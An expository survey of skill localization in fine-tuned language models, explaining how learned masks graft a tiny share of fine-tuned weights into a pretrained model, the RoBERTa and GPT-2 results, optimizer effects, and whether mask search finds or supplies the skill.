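# Sparse Localization of New Skills in Fine-Tuning Weight Updates

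## Fine-tuning, weight updates and what it means to locate a skill

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Its predictions depend on its weights (also called parameters), the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts. Developers usually set these numbers in two stages. Pretraining trains the network on a very large, general body of text and produces a pretrained model. Fine-tuning continues training on data for a narrower task, such as film reviews labeled by whether the critic liked the film, and produces a fine-tuned model that does well at that task.

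Fine-tuning can change every weight in the network, but the new ability may depend on only some of those changes. In *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023) named the problem of finding them skill localization. They found that giving a pretrained model the fine-tuned values of only about 0.01% of its weights could restore more than 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy. Knowing where a skill is located could help engineers store many fine-tuned models in less space, or teach a model one task after another without harming its performance on the earlier ones. Asiaee (2026) adds in *Specialist Mediators* that anyone who wants to edit, monitor or retrain a specialized model has to decide where in the network to do it.

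Fine-tuning takes two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on example inputs paired with the desired outputs. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems, an automatic check decides whether each answer is correct, and training makes the correct answers more likely. Because the model trains on its own answers, the material stays close to what it would already produce, whereas supervised examples may be very different. This difference matters for the weights, since Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that reinforcement learning left most weights unchanged in the models they examined.

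### The parts of a transformer

Almost all current language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up each token's vector (a list of numbers) in a table of embeddings. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, and an output head then turns them into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

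Each layer contains two main blocks. The attention block carries information from one token to another. It multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The larger the dot product of one token's query and another token's key, the more of the second token's value the first token receives. An output matrix then converts the mixture of values into a vector that the rest of the network can use. Several attention heads do this in parallel.

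The feed-forward block processes each token's vector separately. One matrix expands the vector, a simple function sets the negative entries to zero, and another matrix returns the result to the original length. The entries of the expanded vector are the block's neurons. Many newer models have three feed-forward matrices, called gate, up and down. In these models, a neuron's weights are one column of the gate matrix, one column of the up matrix and one row of the down matrix (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, *Weight Patching*, 2026).

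The network also has two much smaller groups of weights, in its biases and in LayerNorm (layer normalization). A bias is a number that the network adds to an entry after a matrix multiplication. LayerNorm brings the entries of a vector to a standard scale, then multiplies and shifts them by learned amounts. In one encoder layer of the original transformer, the attention matrices hold about 1 million weights, the feed-forward matrices about 2 million, and the biases and LayerNorm together fewer than 5,000.

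All of these are weights, and they stay the same whatever text the model reads. An activation is a number the network computes for a particular input, such as the value of one neuron on one film review. Evidence from activations can be misleading about where training stored a skill. Sun and colleagues point out that a component may look decisive only because it collects or amplifies signals from earlier layers, while its own weights have little to do with the skill.

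### Weight updates, masks and regions

The weight update is the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained weights, one number per parameter. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) introduced the name "task vector" for it, and other papers speak of a delta. A mask is a list of zeros and ones, again one per parameter, and the parameters that it marks with a one form a region. Grafting gives the pretrained model the fine-tuned values inside the region and leaves every other weight as it was. As a formula, with the multiplication done entry by entry:

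grafted weights = pretrained weights + mask × weight update

A network with four weights is enough to show the arithmetic.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 | Weight 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.50 | −1.20 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.52 | −1.20 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Weight update | 0.02 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| Mask | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Grafted | 0.50 | −1.20 | 0.90 | 0.75 |

The mask keeps the changes to weights 3 and 4 and discards the small change to weight 1. A mask of four ones would reproduce the fine-tuned model, and a mask of four zeros would reproduce the pretrained model. Four weights allow only sixteen masks, so one could try them all, but a real model has far too many possible masks for that.

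Two fractions describe how concentrated a change is. The share kept is the fraction of parameters inside the region, which is set by whoever chooses the mask after training. Here it is two out of four, or 50%. The share unchanged is the fraction of parameters that training left as they were, so it is fixed once the training run ends. Here it is 25%, because only weight 2 stayed the same.

Papers use "sparsity" for both the share of weight changes kept and the share of weights left unchanged. Work on grafting uses the first meaning. In *Localize-and-Stitch* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a method for combining fine-tuned models, a "sparsity level" of 1% describes a small region. Work on reinforcement learning uses the second meaning. Mukherjee and colleagues define update sparsity as one minus the fraction of parameters that changed, so a sparsity of 86% means that 14% of the weights changed.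 *SparseRL-Sync* (2026), on sending updated weights between machines during training, follows the same convention. A low figure in a grafting paper and a high figure in a reinforcement learning paper can therefore both mean that the changes are concentrated in a few weights. Neither figure means that the model itself is sparse, since a network may have almost no zeros among its weights even if few of them changed.

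Both fractions also depend on how one counts. Panigrahi and colleagues give 0.01% as fewer than 8,500 parameters, which implies a total of about 85 million. That is roughly the number of weights in their model's layers, leaving out the embeddings and the output head, which they held fixed during most of their fine-tuning. The share unchanged depends on what counts as a change. Mukherjee and colleagues treat two values as equal if they differ by no more than 0.00001, and *SparseRL-Sync* notes that a change lost to rounding in a 16-bit number format may still be present in a 32-bit one.

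### What counts as a skill

In this literature, a skill is the ability to do the task that the model was fine-tuned on. *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* defines a task as a dataset and a loss function, which is a formula that scores the model's errors. In practice, a model has a skill if it scores well on test examples that it did not see in training. This definition is narrow, but it lets researchers measure a skill before and after they change the model's weights.

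Defining a skill as accuracy on one test set leaves out much of what people ordinarily mean by the word. Panigrahi and colleagues observe that human skill includes some awareness of having done badly, and that it transfers to new settings: someone who can throw a baseball can usually throw a tennis ball. Accuracy measures neither of these, nor how the model reached its answers. *The learner who does not learn* (2026) describes a tutoring model that met its training objective by reproducing phrases from the training examples word for word.

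A score also does not show how much of the ability was new. Suppose a pretrained model gets 80% of the test examples right, the fine-tuned model 92% and a grafted model 88%. The graft has restored about 96% of the fine-tuned accuracy, but only two thirds of the gain from fine-tuning. Papers report both kinds of percentage. The share of the gain is the stricter measure and is more relevant to where the new skill lies.

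### Sufficient, necessary and unique regions

If grafting a region's fine-tuned values into the pretrained model restores the test score, the region is sufficient for the skill. This does not show that the region is necessary, meaning that the fine-tuned model would lose the skill if the region's weights went back to their pretrained values. It also does not show that the region is unique, since another set of weights might work too.

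The four-weight network shows why. Suppose the score rises if, and only if, weights 3 and 4 both change. The change to weight 4 is then necessary but not sufficient, while the two changes together are necessary and sufficient. Now suppose that changing either weight 1 or weight 3 is enough to raise the score. Each change is then sufficient but not necessary, because undoing one leaves the other in place.

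In *Bigram Subnetworks*, Chang and Bergen (2025) draw the same distinction for parts of a network in general. A part that alone performs one step of a longer computation is necessary but not sufficient, while a part that duplicates another's work is sufficient but not necessary. They also require minimality, meaning that a part contains nothing irrelevant. Without that condition the whole model would qualify, since it is trivially necessary and sufficient for everything it does.

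To test sufficiency, one grafts only the region, while to test necessity, one grafts everything except the region by swapping the mask's zeros and ones. In the table above, this swap would give weights of 0.52, −1.20, 0.30 and 0.80. In *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025) ran both tests, though on whole components at chosen positions in the text instead of single weights. They ran both because a successful sufficiency test does not rule out other pathways to the same answer.

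Uniqueness is harder to establish. A sufficient region is almost never strictly unique, because adding an idle weight to it produces another sufficient region. The interesting case is two sufficient regions with no weights in common. Neither is then necessary, provided that the rest of the weight update does no harm. Yavuz (2026) raises the problem for neurons in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* Showing that removing 18 neurons changes a model's answer doesn't establish whether removing four would have been enough, or whether removing four entirely different neurons would have had the same effect. Yavuz worked with groups of 12 neurons and could test all 4,096 subsets of each, but a region of several thousand weights has far too many subsets to test.

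Asiaee looks for the components that carry a gain from fine-tuning, but notes that more than one set may carry the same gain. Asiaee treats whether the skill could be trained into those components from the start as a separate question. According to *Functional Subnetwork Localization for Efficient Continual Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), a sparse mask does not by itself establish that a model contains causally independent modules.

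"Sufficient" here always means sufficient given the pretrained model. A few thousand grafted weights work only in combination with the millions of others set during pretraining. This distinguishes grafting from an older idea described in similar terms. In *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle and Carbin (2018) proposed that a large, randomly initialized network contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match the full network's test accuracy with no more training than the full network received. To find it, they train the network, set its smallest weights to zero, return the others to their starting values and retrain only those. Grafting instead leaves the other weights at their pretrained values and requires no retraining.

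### Why one would expect a skill to be spread out

Panigrahi and colleagues write that, before looking, one would expect newly learned skills to be diffuse. This is the obvious guess because of how training works. In its plainest form, gradient descent measures the slope of the loss with respect to each weight, then moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. For a small step, the loss changes by approximately the sum of each weight's slope times its change. Since the change is proportional to the slope, the size of each term grows with the square of the slope, and every weight with a nonzero slope contributes to the improvement. Sun and colleagues use a similar sum of slope times change to estimate how much the new weights of each component matter.

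Nothing in this procedure favors concentrating the improvement in a few weights. In a network with 85 million weights, one would expect the improvement to consist of millions of small contributions, and a graft of one weight in ten thousand to recover very little of it, even if the weights were well chosen. For so small a region to recover nearly all of the improvement, either the contributions would have to be extremely unequal, or they would have to combine in a way that isn't simply additive, so that a few changes alone could produce the same improvement as the whole update in a different way.

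## Model grafting: learning which fine-tuned weights to keep

It is easy to test whether a small region carries a new skill by building the grafted model and scoring it, but choosing the region is hard. Panigrahi and colleagues treated this choice as a separate training problem. They kept the pretrained and fine-tuned weights fixed and trained only the mask.

They wanted the mask to have very few ones and the grafted model's loss on the task to stay close to the fine-tuned model's. These aims conflict because leaving a weight out of the region discards part of the fine-tuning.

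### The search over masks

The problem they set is to find the mask that gives the lowest loss among all masks with at most *s* ones:

minimize loss(pretrained weights + mask × weight update), with at most *s* ones in the mask

Trying every mask is infeasible because the number of ways to choose 8,500 weights out of 85 million has more than 37,000 digits. Gradient descent doesn't apply directly either, because a mask entry that can only be zero or one can't be adjusted in small steps.

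The usual remedy is to let the entries take values between 0 and 1. Panigrahi and colleagues give each weight a real-valued score *S* and pass it through the sigmoid function, σ(*S*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*S*), which maps very negative scores to nearly 0 and very positive ones to nearly 1. Because the sigmoid is smooth, the loss has a slope with respect to every score, and ordinary gradient descent can adjust them all at once.

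They also start from a rough guess. Before the search begins, they rank the weights by how far fine-tuning moved them and mark the top few as the starting mask. The score then controls how far each entry departs from that guess:

mask = start × (1 − σ(*S*)) + (1 − start) × σ(*S*)

The formula reduces to σ(*S*) for a weight outside the starting mask, where start is zero, and to 1 − σ(*S*) for a weight inside it. All the scores begin at negative values, so σ(*S*) is close to zero and the formula initially gives almost exactly the starting mask. As a score rises, its weight joins the region if it started outside and leaves if it started inside.

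For the smallest regions, the starting mask contained the 0.001% of weights that moved most during fine-tuning, or about 850 of 85 million. The finished regions could contain up to 8,500 weights, and the paper gives about 5,000 as typical in one passage. Most of the weights in a region of that size must therefore have been added by the search.

The relaxed problem doesn't limit the number of ones in the mask, so Panigrahi and colleagues limit it by stopping after 100 gradient steps, which gives only the scores with the steepest slopes time to rise. They mention that a penalty on the mask's size could also keep it small, but found that a short run was enough. In later work, He and colleagues dropped the starting mask and added such a penalty, an L1 term proportional to the sum of the mask's entries, which gives finer control over the size of the region. At the end they round every entry to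 zero or one.

### One weight, step by step

The learning rate, the number by which gradient descent multiplies each slope to get the size of its step, was 10 million for the mask. For the fine-tuning itself it was between 0.001 and 0.01. The chain rule explains the difference. For a weight outside the starting mask, the slope of the loss with respect to its score is a product of three factors:

slope for the score = σ(*S*) × (1 − σ(*S*)) × movement × slope for the weight

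Here movement is the weight's entry in the weight update, and the last factor is the slope of the loss with respect to the weight itself, measured in the current grafted model. All three factors are small, and the first is tiny at the start because σ(*S*) is close to zero.

Suppose that fine-tuning moved a weight A from 0.3000 to 0.3010, that the loss falls by 0.0004 per unit increase in the weight, and that the score starts at −5. (The figures are invented, and the slope is held constant for simplicity.) The mask entry starts at σ(−5) = 0.0067, so the first factor is 0.00665. The product of the three factors is −0.00000000266. The first step would change the score only in the eleventh decimal place with a learning rate of 0.01, but would raise it by 0.027 with a learning rate of 10 million.

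A second weight, B, also moved by 0.0010, but the slope of the loss for B is only one eighth as steep. The table tracks the mask entries for both weights.

| Step | Mask entry, weight A | Mask entry, weight B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| 20 | 0.014 | 0.007 |
| 40 | 0.25 | 0.008 |
| 50 | 0.97 | 0.008 |
| 100 | above 0.99 | 0.010 |

Weight A's entry barely changes for 20 steps, then rises increasingly fast because the first factor grows as the entry moves away from zero. After rounding, weight A joins the region and takes its fine-tuned value of 0.3010. Weight B's entry rounds to zero, so weight B returns to its pretrained value. It would have joined the region after about 320 steps.

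The number of steps therefore sets a threshold. With these starting scores, a weight joins within 100 steps only if its movement times its slope exceeds about 0.00000016, and a longer run lowers the threshold so that more weights join. Because the search also uses slope, it can do better than a ranking by movement alone, which would have tied A and B. In a real run, the slopes change as other weights join, so the search can also favor weights that work well in combination. Once the loss is low, the remaining slopes shrink and fewer weights pass the threshold.

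### Results on RoBERTa and GPT-2

Panigrahi and colleagues ran most of their experiments on RoBERTa-base, a 2019 language model pretrained to fill in missing words. They fine-tuned it on 13 classification tasks, most of them from GLUE, a standard collection of language-understanding tests. In seven tasks, the model classifies a single sentence or passage, for instance by whether a film review is favorable or what topic a news item covers. In the other six, it compares two texts to decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, whether a passage answers a question, or whether two questions mean the same thing. The researchers presented each example as a sentence with a gap, so the model could answer by filling in a word, much as it did in pretraining.

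They trained on 64 and on 4,096 examples per class, with five random samples of the data for each size. They used plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a small random batch of examples. For each fine-tuned model, they then learned a region of at most 0.01% of the weights.

With 4,096 examples per class, the grafted models averaged 91.3 on the single-sentence tasks, compared with 92.0 for the fine-tuned models. On the sentence-pair tasks, they averaged 80.9, compared with 84.3. These scores are accuracies in percent, except on the two paraphrase tasks, which use F1, a measure that balances missed positives against false ones. On SST-2, a film-review task, the grafted model scored 92.4 and the fine-tuned model 92.3. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, the grafted model scored 3.8 points lower than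 the fine-tuned one. With 64 examples per class, grafting lowered the average from 89.1 to 87.7 on single-sentence tasks and from 73.3 to 70.6 on sentence pairs.

According to the paper's summary, grafting recovers at least 95% of the fine-tuned performance on every dataset. This is true for all the tasks tested with 4,096 examples. With 64 examples, grafting falls just short of 95% on three of the 13 tasks: TREC question classification (86.8 against 93.1 for the fine-tuned model), the SNLI sentence-pair task (72.1 against 76.5) and the MRPC paraphrase task (76.9 against 82.5).

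Two models can be equally accurate but make different mistakes, so Panigrahi and colleagues also counted how often the grafted and fine-tuned models chose the same label. Their text reports 93% agreement on single-sentence tasks and 86% on sentence-pair tasks, but their task-by-task figures average 95.2% and 88.9%. QNLI, the task of deciding whether a passage answers a question, has only two labels, so exactly one model is right whenever they disagree. This lets us work out how often each one is right. They disagree on 11.1% of the examples, with only the fine-tuned model right on about 7.2% and only the grafted model right on about 3.9%.

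He et al. reran the 2023 method on 12 tasks with the same pretrained model. The grafts scored 80.1 on average, compared with 81.1 for full fine-tuning and 80.4 for their own version with the L1 penalty. More than one group has therefore found that a learned mask restores nearly all of the score on these tasks, and the exact form of the search seems to matter little.

GPT-2 small, a model of similar size that predicts the next word, needed larger regions, so Panigrahi and colleagues let each graft use up to 0.05% of its weights (42,500). With 4,096 examples, the grafts scored on average 1.2 points below the fine-tuned model on single-sentence tasks and 3.4 points below it on sentence-pair tasks. On three of the six pair tasks (MNLI, SNLI and MRPC), they recovered a little less than 95% of the fine-tuned score. With 64 examples, there was hardly any skill to locate on most pair tasks, because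 fine-tuned GPT-2 did little better than guessing.

Panigrahi and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa in the older way, with a new output layer that predicts the label from the vector of a marker token at the start of the text. Sparse regions worked equally well there, so the gap-filling format does not explain the earlier results.

### How other regions of the same size do

A learned region would not be very informative if almost any few thousand weights could restore the skill, so Panigrahi and colleagues also grafted regions chosen in other ways. The table gives scores for four tasks with 4,096 examples per class. Every region contains 0.01% of the weights. The third column of scores uses the weights with the highest Fisher information, which measures how strongly the pretrained model's predictions respond to a small change in each weight.

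| Task | Fine-tuned | Learned region | Highest Fisher information | Random region | Share of the gain restored by the learned region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 92.3 | 92.4 | 90.8 | 77.8 | 101% |
| AG News (topics) | 92.7 | 91.1 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 94% |
| QNLI (questions and passages) | 88.0 | 84.7 | 65.1 | 50.7 | 91% |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 79.6 | 76.3 | 57.0 | 51.6 | 88% |

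Grafting a random region restores almost none of the gain from fine-tuning. On QNLI, accuracy stays at about chance even when the random region is made a hundred times larger, or 1% of all weights. A model with so few random changes is practically the pretrained model, so the last column uses its score as the pretrained baseline when measuring the gain. By this stricter measure, the grafts still recover most of the gain, but on the harder tasks they lose about a tenth of it, while the raw percentages suggest a loss of a twentieth.

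The Fisher regions do well on film reviews and poorly on the other tasks, and they share few weights with the learned regions. For three of the four tasks, fewer than 10% of the weights in either region are in both. The Fisher measure uses only the pretrained model, so it can find weights that matter to the predictions in general, but it doesn't account for how fine-tuning changed them.

Ranking weights by how far they moved does use that information, but it performs much worse than the learned mask when the region is very small. The gap narrows as the region grows. On their 12 tasks, He and colleagues also found that a region of the most-moved weights had to be larger than a learned one to restore the same score. Distance moved is a fair first guess, so it serves as the starting mask, but many weights that moved far contribute little.

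Biases make up about 0.1% of the weights, ten times as many as a learned region contains. Training only the biases from the start works about as well as full fine-tuning on these tasks. But when Panigrahi and colleagues grafted only the biases from a model in which every layer had been free to change, the result was poor. This is direct evidence that the weights that can learn a skill on their own can differ from the weights that hold it after ordinary fine-tuning.

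Another control sets the weights outside the region to zero, as in the lottery ticket work, instead of to their pretrained values. Without retraining, this failed even when the region held 90% of the weights.

Finally, Panigrahi and colleagues returned to the pretrained model and trained only the weights in the learned region, keeping the rest fixed. On SST-2 and AG News, the retrained regions scored about the same as the grafts. On QNLI they scored 87.4, compared with 84.7 for the graft and 88.0 for full fine-tuning, and on QQP they scored 78.1, compared with 76.3 and 79.6. Since training 0.01% of the weights can nearly match full fine-tuning, most of the graft's shortfall on these two tasks came from the values of those weights rather than from having too few of them. Fine-tuning had set those values alongside millions of other changes, and they work slightly less well without those changes.

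### Larger regions and more training data

Enlarging the region recovers the remaining performance only slowly. On QNLI, the score is 84.7 with 0.01% of the weights, 86.0 with either 0.05% or 0.1%, 86.5 with 1%, and 88.0 with the whole weight update. Making the region 100 times larger adds 1.8 points, and the other 99% of the weights add the last 1.5. The skill is very concentrated, but some of it seems to be spread thinly across the network, as one would expect from the simple picture of gradient descent.

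To test whether small regions suffice only because the models saw few examples, Panigrahi and colleagues repeated the experiment with up to 50,000 examples per class, close to the size of the full training sets. They merged four sentiment tasks into one to have enough data, and trained the masks for ten times as many passes. Grafted models with regions of 0.03%, about 25,000 weights, scored as follows.

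| Task | Fine-tuned | Graft, 0.03% of weights | Graft, 0.12% of weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment (four datasets merged) | 89.2 | 89.5 | 89.4 |
| AG News | 92.8 | 91.9 | 91.9 |
| QNLI | 91.8 | 88.9 | 89.6 |
| SNLI | 88.6 | 85.9 | 86.3 |

With about twelve times the data, a region three times as large was enough to recover more than 95% of each score. Panigrahi and colleagues suggest that each task may have its own roughly fixed region size, which doesn't grow in proportion to the data, but two amounts of data are weak evidence for this. The smallest region they report for the larger runs is 0.03%, so the table doesn't rule out that 0.01% would have done nearly as well.

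They also tracked regions during training. They picked a point where the gap between training and test accuracy had begun to widen, and learned a region that reproduced the model's answers at that point. Then they grafted the same region with weights saved at other points in the run. The grafted model's accuracy rose with the full model's but leveled off sooner. They interpret this to mean that the model learns the core of the skill early in training and details outside the region later.

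That fits another observation. Fully fine-tuned models got every QNLI training example right but only 88% of the test examples, a gap of 12 points. When Panigrahi and colleagues trained only the weights in a region, the gap was about one point, because a few thousand weights can't memorize the training set. They back this up with a theorem. For a region of *s* weights, each of which can take *q* different values, and *n* training examples, the gap between training and test loss is with high probability at most about

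√(*s* × log *q* / *n*)

plus smaller terms. The formula has the right shape, since fewer weights or more examples make the gap smaller. As a number it guarantees nothing here. With 5,000 weights stored in 32 bits and 8,192 examples it comes to about 3.7, and the theorem assumes a loss that never exceeds 1. The measured gap is the better evidence.

### Dependence on the optimizer

All the results so far come from models fine-tuned with SGD. Most people who fine-tune language models use AdamW instead, and the method largely failed on models fine-tuned with it on a single task. Panigrahi and colleagues tried SST-2 and QNLI and did not find a sparse region that restored good performance on either.

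This is the most serious limit on the main result. The two optimizers produce models of similar accuracy on these tasks when the embeddings stay fixed, so the concentration of a skill in 0.01% of the weights must depend on how training moved the weights, not only on the task and the pretrained model.

The paper doesn't explain why, but the way the two optimizers update weights suggests a reason. SGD moves a weight in proportion to its slope. AdamW divides by a running average of the size of the weight's recent slopes, so a weight with a shallow slope moves about as far as one with a steep slope. If one weight's slope is 100 times another's, its contribution (slope times movement) is about 10,000 times as large under SGD, but only about 100 times as large under AdamW. Small contributions therefore make up a larger share of the total under AdamW, and a tiny region captures less of it. How far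 a weight moves also becomes a poorer guide to its importance, which would make the starting mask worse.

Adding an L1 penalty on weight movement made sparse grafts work again for models trained with AdamW. During fine-tuning, Panigrahi and colleagues added to the loss 0.001 times the sum of the absolute differences between the weights and their pretrained values. This penalty pulls every weight toward its pretrained value with the same force, however far the weight has moved. A weight stays at or near its pretrained value when the gradient of the task loss is weaker than this pull, so only weights with a strong effect on the task loss move away.

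However, the penalty changes the model being studied. Training with it can make a skill easy to locate, but this doesn't show that an ordinary AdamW model has a compact skill that wasn't found in the search.

Panigrahi and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa on eight datasets at once, covering sentiment, classification, paraphrase and inference, and then learned a separate region for each task within the model. In this multi-task setting, AdamW models did have good sparse regions without any penalty, and adding the penalty made no clear difference. Each region helped its own task and a few similar ones, and the regions overlapped little. They speculate that having to do well on many tasks together pushes the model to keep its skills separate.

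The multi-task and single-task results aren't directly comparable, because the multi-task search began from an empty mask and the single-task searches began from the weights that had moved most. If AdamW makes movement a poor guide to which weights to keep, the bad starting point might explain part of the single-task failure. Running the single-task search from an empty mask would help settle this.

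### Larger generative models

RoBERTa-base and GPT-2 small each have somewhat more than 100 million weights, and the tests were classification tasks with a few labels. As of December 2026, no published work appears to have replicated the result on a larger generative model by learning a mask over individual weights and restoring a fine-tuned skill with roughly 0.01% of them. Several later works come close in some respects.

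The nearest example, by He and colleagues, predates 2025. They learned masks for three fine-tuned versions of GPT2-XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, and kept 1% of the weights, a hundred times the share that Panigrahi and colleagues kept in RoBERTa. To keep the test questions out of the search, they learned the masks on other datasets with a similar purpose. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the graft scored 47.5, against 47.2 for the fine-tuned model. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, the graft scored 43.6, against 48.8. On MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, it scored 26.4, against 27.3. Guessing would score about 25 on MMLU, so the fine-tuned model had almost no skill there to restore. The ARC result is encouraging, but all three tests are multiple-choice.

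Work on bigger models has grafted weights in larger groups. *Weight Patching*, by Sun and colleagues, copies whole neurons, or the query and output weights of attention heads, from instruction-tuned Llama models of 3 to 13 billion weights into their base versions. On one task, answering entirely in capital letters, copying the neurons that their method ranked highest restored a substantial part of the behavior, and copying attention heads restored much less. One test copied 2,000 neurons at a time. In the 3-billion-weight model, where each neuron has about 9,000 weights, that is about 18 million weights, or roughly 0.6% of the model. This suggests that a behavior in free text can also depend on a small part of the weight update, although that part is far larger than a few thousand weights.

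Nief and colleagues applied the same grafting formula to Llama 3, Gemma, Pythia and GPT2-XL, which they had fine-tuned on invented facts about films. Their graft was sparse over tokens rather than weights. It used all the fine-tuned weights at chosen tokens and all the pretrained weights elsewhere. Using the fine-tuned weights only at the first actor's name and at the last token before the answer nearly restored full performance. This shows at which tokens the model uses a new fact, and their follow-up tests narrow it to certain components, but the results don't bound how few weights would be enough.

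*Transferring an analysis of human brain organization to language models* (2026) works at the coarsest level. It replaces all the weights in a run of consecutive layers of an instruction-tuned model with those of a reasoning-trained model of the same design, with no further training. *Boosting Large Language Models with Mask Fine-Tuning* (2025) learns a mask over the weights of a fully fine-tuned language model, but it removes the masked weights instead of restoring their pretrained values. It therefore tests which fine-tuned weights a model can do without, but not how little of the weight update would be enough.

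Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) give a reason for caution about long answers in *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* They trained small models of 0.5 to 1 billion weights on long worked solutions from larger reasoning models. They used LoRA, which confines each matrix's weight update to a few directions, here 16. Updates trained on different versions of the long-solution data shared between 5 and 8 of these directions. Kim and colleagues grafted the shared part into a model trained on short answers. At twice its normal strength, the graft brought out a reasoning model's habits early in the response, such as writing "wait" and "recheck", but the model rarely finished a solution.

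The scores on RoBERTa are a poor guide to how large a region a long-form skill would need, because they come from classification tasks, where each answer is a single word. A graft that agrees with the full model nine times out of ten will score nearly as well on these tasks. But a worked solution needs hundreds of words in sequence, and a mistake in any of them can lead to errors in the rest.

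## Whether a learned mask finds the skill or supplies it

A grafting experiment uses labeled examples twice, first to fine-tune the weights and then to search for a region of weight changes to keep. Panigrahi and colleagues interpret the result to mean that fine-tuning put the skill in those weights and the search found it there. But the search lowers the task loss by gradient descent, which is itself a kind of training. It might assemble a working classifier from almost any large set of weight changes, in which case the region would be weak evidence of where fine-tuning put the skill.

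The search procedure could supply the skill rather than find it. It adds a weight to the region if the weight's movement, multiplied by the slope of the loss, lowers the loss enough, regardless of what caused the movement. If the sign of each entry in the weight update were flipped at random, then to a first approximation about half the entries would raise the loss and half would lower it. The search could then fill a region of 8,500 weights from the 17,000 with the largest effects, by taking the half that lower the loss. The loss would still fall, even though the direction of each change was random.

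### How much a mask can store

One might reply that a list of zeros and ones is too simple to hold a skill. The capacity of a mask in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible masks. For 8,500 weights out of 85 million, it is

log₂(number of masks) ≈ 8,500 × log₂(*e* × 85,000,000 / 8,500) ≈ 8,500 × 14.73 ≈ 125,000 bits

A training set with 4,096 examples in each of two classes has 8,192 labels, which hold at most 8,192 bits. The mask can hold 15 times that many. AG News has four classes, so its 16,384 labels hold up to 32,768 bits, about a quarter of the mask's capacity.

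The region's small size does not rule out that the mask memorized the training labels. The number of possible masks does not show that it did, because many masks produce nearly the same model and 100 gradient steps from one starting point can reach only a few of them. Panigrahi and colleagues also observe that sparse grafts could not fit the training set perfectly, and memorized labels would not help on the test examples used for scoring. The more serious worry is that the search learned a general rule from the labels, which can take far fewer bits than storing them.

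Their generalization theorem includes a term for the number of different regions the search would return across training sets for the same task. They expect this number to be small because they find that such regions overlap heavily. If so, the training examples influence the choice of region far less than 125,000 bits would allow. They do not say how large the overlap is.

### Abilities that come from masks alone

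Several groups have trained masks over networks that had never learned the task, so there was no skill to find. In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) froze small image classifiers at their random initial weights and learned only which weights to set to zero. The learned mask raised accuracy on handwritten digits from about 10%, no better than chance, to nearly 98%. They concluded that masking can be a form of training.

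Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019), in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?*, extended this to ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They kept 30% of the weights in a large network whose weights had random signs and the same magnitude within each layer. The resulting network matched the accuracy of a smaller, fully trained network with about as many weights. In their tests on smaller images, accuracy was best with 30% to 70% of the weights kept and worst near either extreme. They attribute this to the number of possible masks, which is largest when half the weights are kept.

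The method in *Slot Machines* (2021) is closer in form to grafting, because each connection takes one of two fixed values instead of a value or zero. Both values are random, yet choosing well between them gave 97.0% accuracy on handwritten digits.

Masks also work on pretrained networks. In *Piggyback*, Mallya, Davis and Lazebnik (2018) took a network trained on ImageNet, left its weights fixed, and learned a mask and a new output layer for each new task. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2020) did the same with language models, including RoBERTa-base, in *Masking as an Efficient Alternative to Finetuning for Pretrained Language Models*. They also left the new output layer at its random values and learned a mask for it. The table gives accuracies in percent.

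| Work | Weights under the mask | Task | Masked network | Same network with trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Random | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Random | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 76.3 | 78.3 |
| Ramanujan and colleagues | Random | ImageNet | 73.3 | 78.1 |
| Mallya and colleagues | Pretrained on ImageNet | Bird species | 79.0 | 78.7 |
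| Zhao and colleagues | Pretrained RoBERTa | SST-2 (film reviews) | 94.5 | 95.0 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Pretrained RoBERTa | QNLI (questions and passages) | 92.4 | 92.9 |

The RoBERTa results challenge skill localization most directly because they involve the same pretrained model and some of the same tasks. The procedure used no fine-tuned weights, yet the masked model came within two points of the fine-tuned one on ten of eleven tasks. The exception was RTE, the task with the least training data, where the masked model scored 69.2 and the fine-tuned one 78.2. A BERT model masked for SST-2 also correctly classified 84.8% of film reviews from a different collection, compared with 85.3% for a fine-tuned one, so the masks had not simply memorized labels.

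All these masks changed far more weights than a graft does. The *Piggyback* masks for one network set between 4.5% and 43% of the weights to zero, depending on the task, and 4.5% is about 6 million weights. When Zhao and colleagues started their search with only 1% of the weights at zero, the results were worse than with 3% to 10%. The experiments show that training a mask can supply a skill, but not that a mask that changes only a few thousand weights can.

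### Evidence that the weight update holds the skill

Counting repeats, the search used about as many labeled examples as fine-tuning did, so its small number of steps does not show that it was too short to teach a task. Panigrahi and colleagues ran the search for only 100 steps, but with 4,096 examples per class, each step used 1,024 examples. On a two-class task, that makes about 102,000 examples, or twelve passes through the data. Fine-tuning took 16,384 steps with two to eight examples each, or between 33,000 and 131,000 examples.

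The search can also work with much less data. He et al. report that their version needs as few as eight examples per class and ten passes. In a two-class task, that is sixteen labels, which can teach a model very little. This is therefore better evidence that the mask finds the skill rather than supplies it, provided that the graft scores well above a model fine-tuned on the same sixteen examples.

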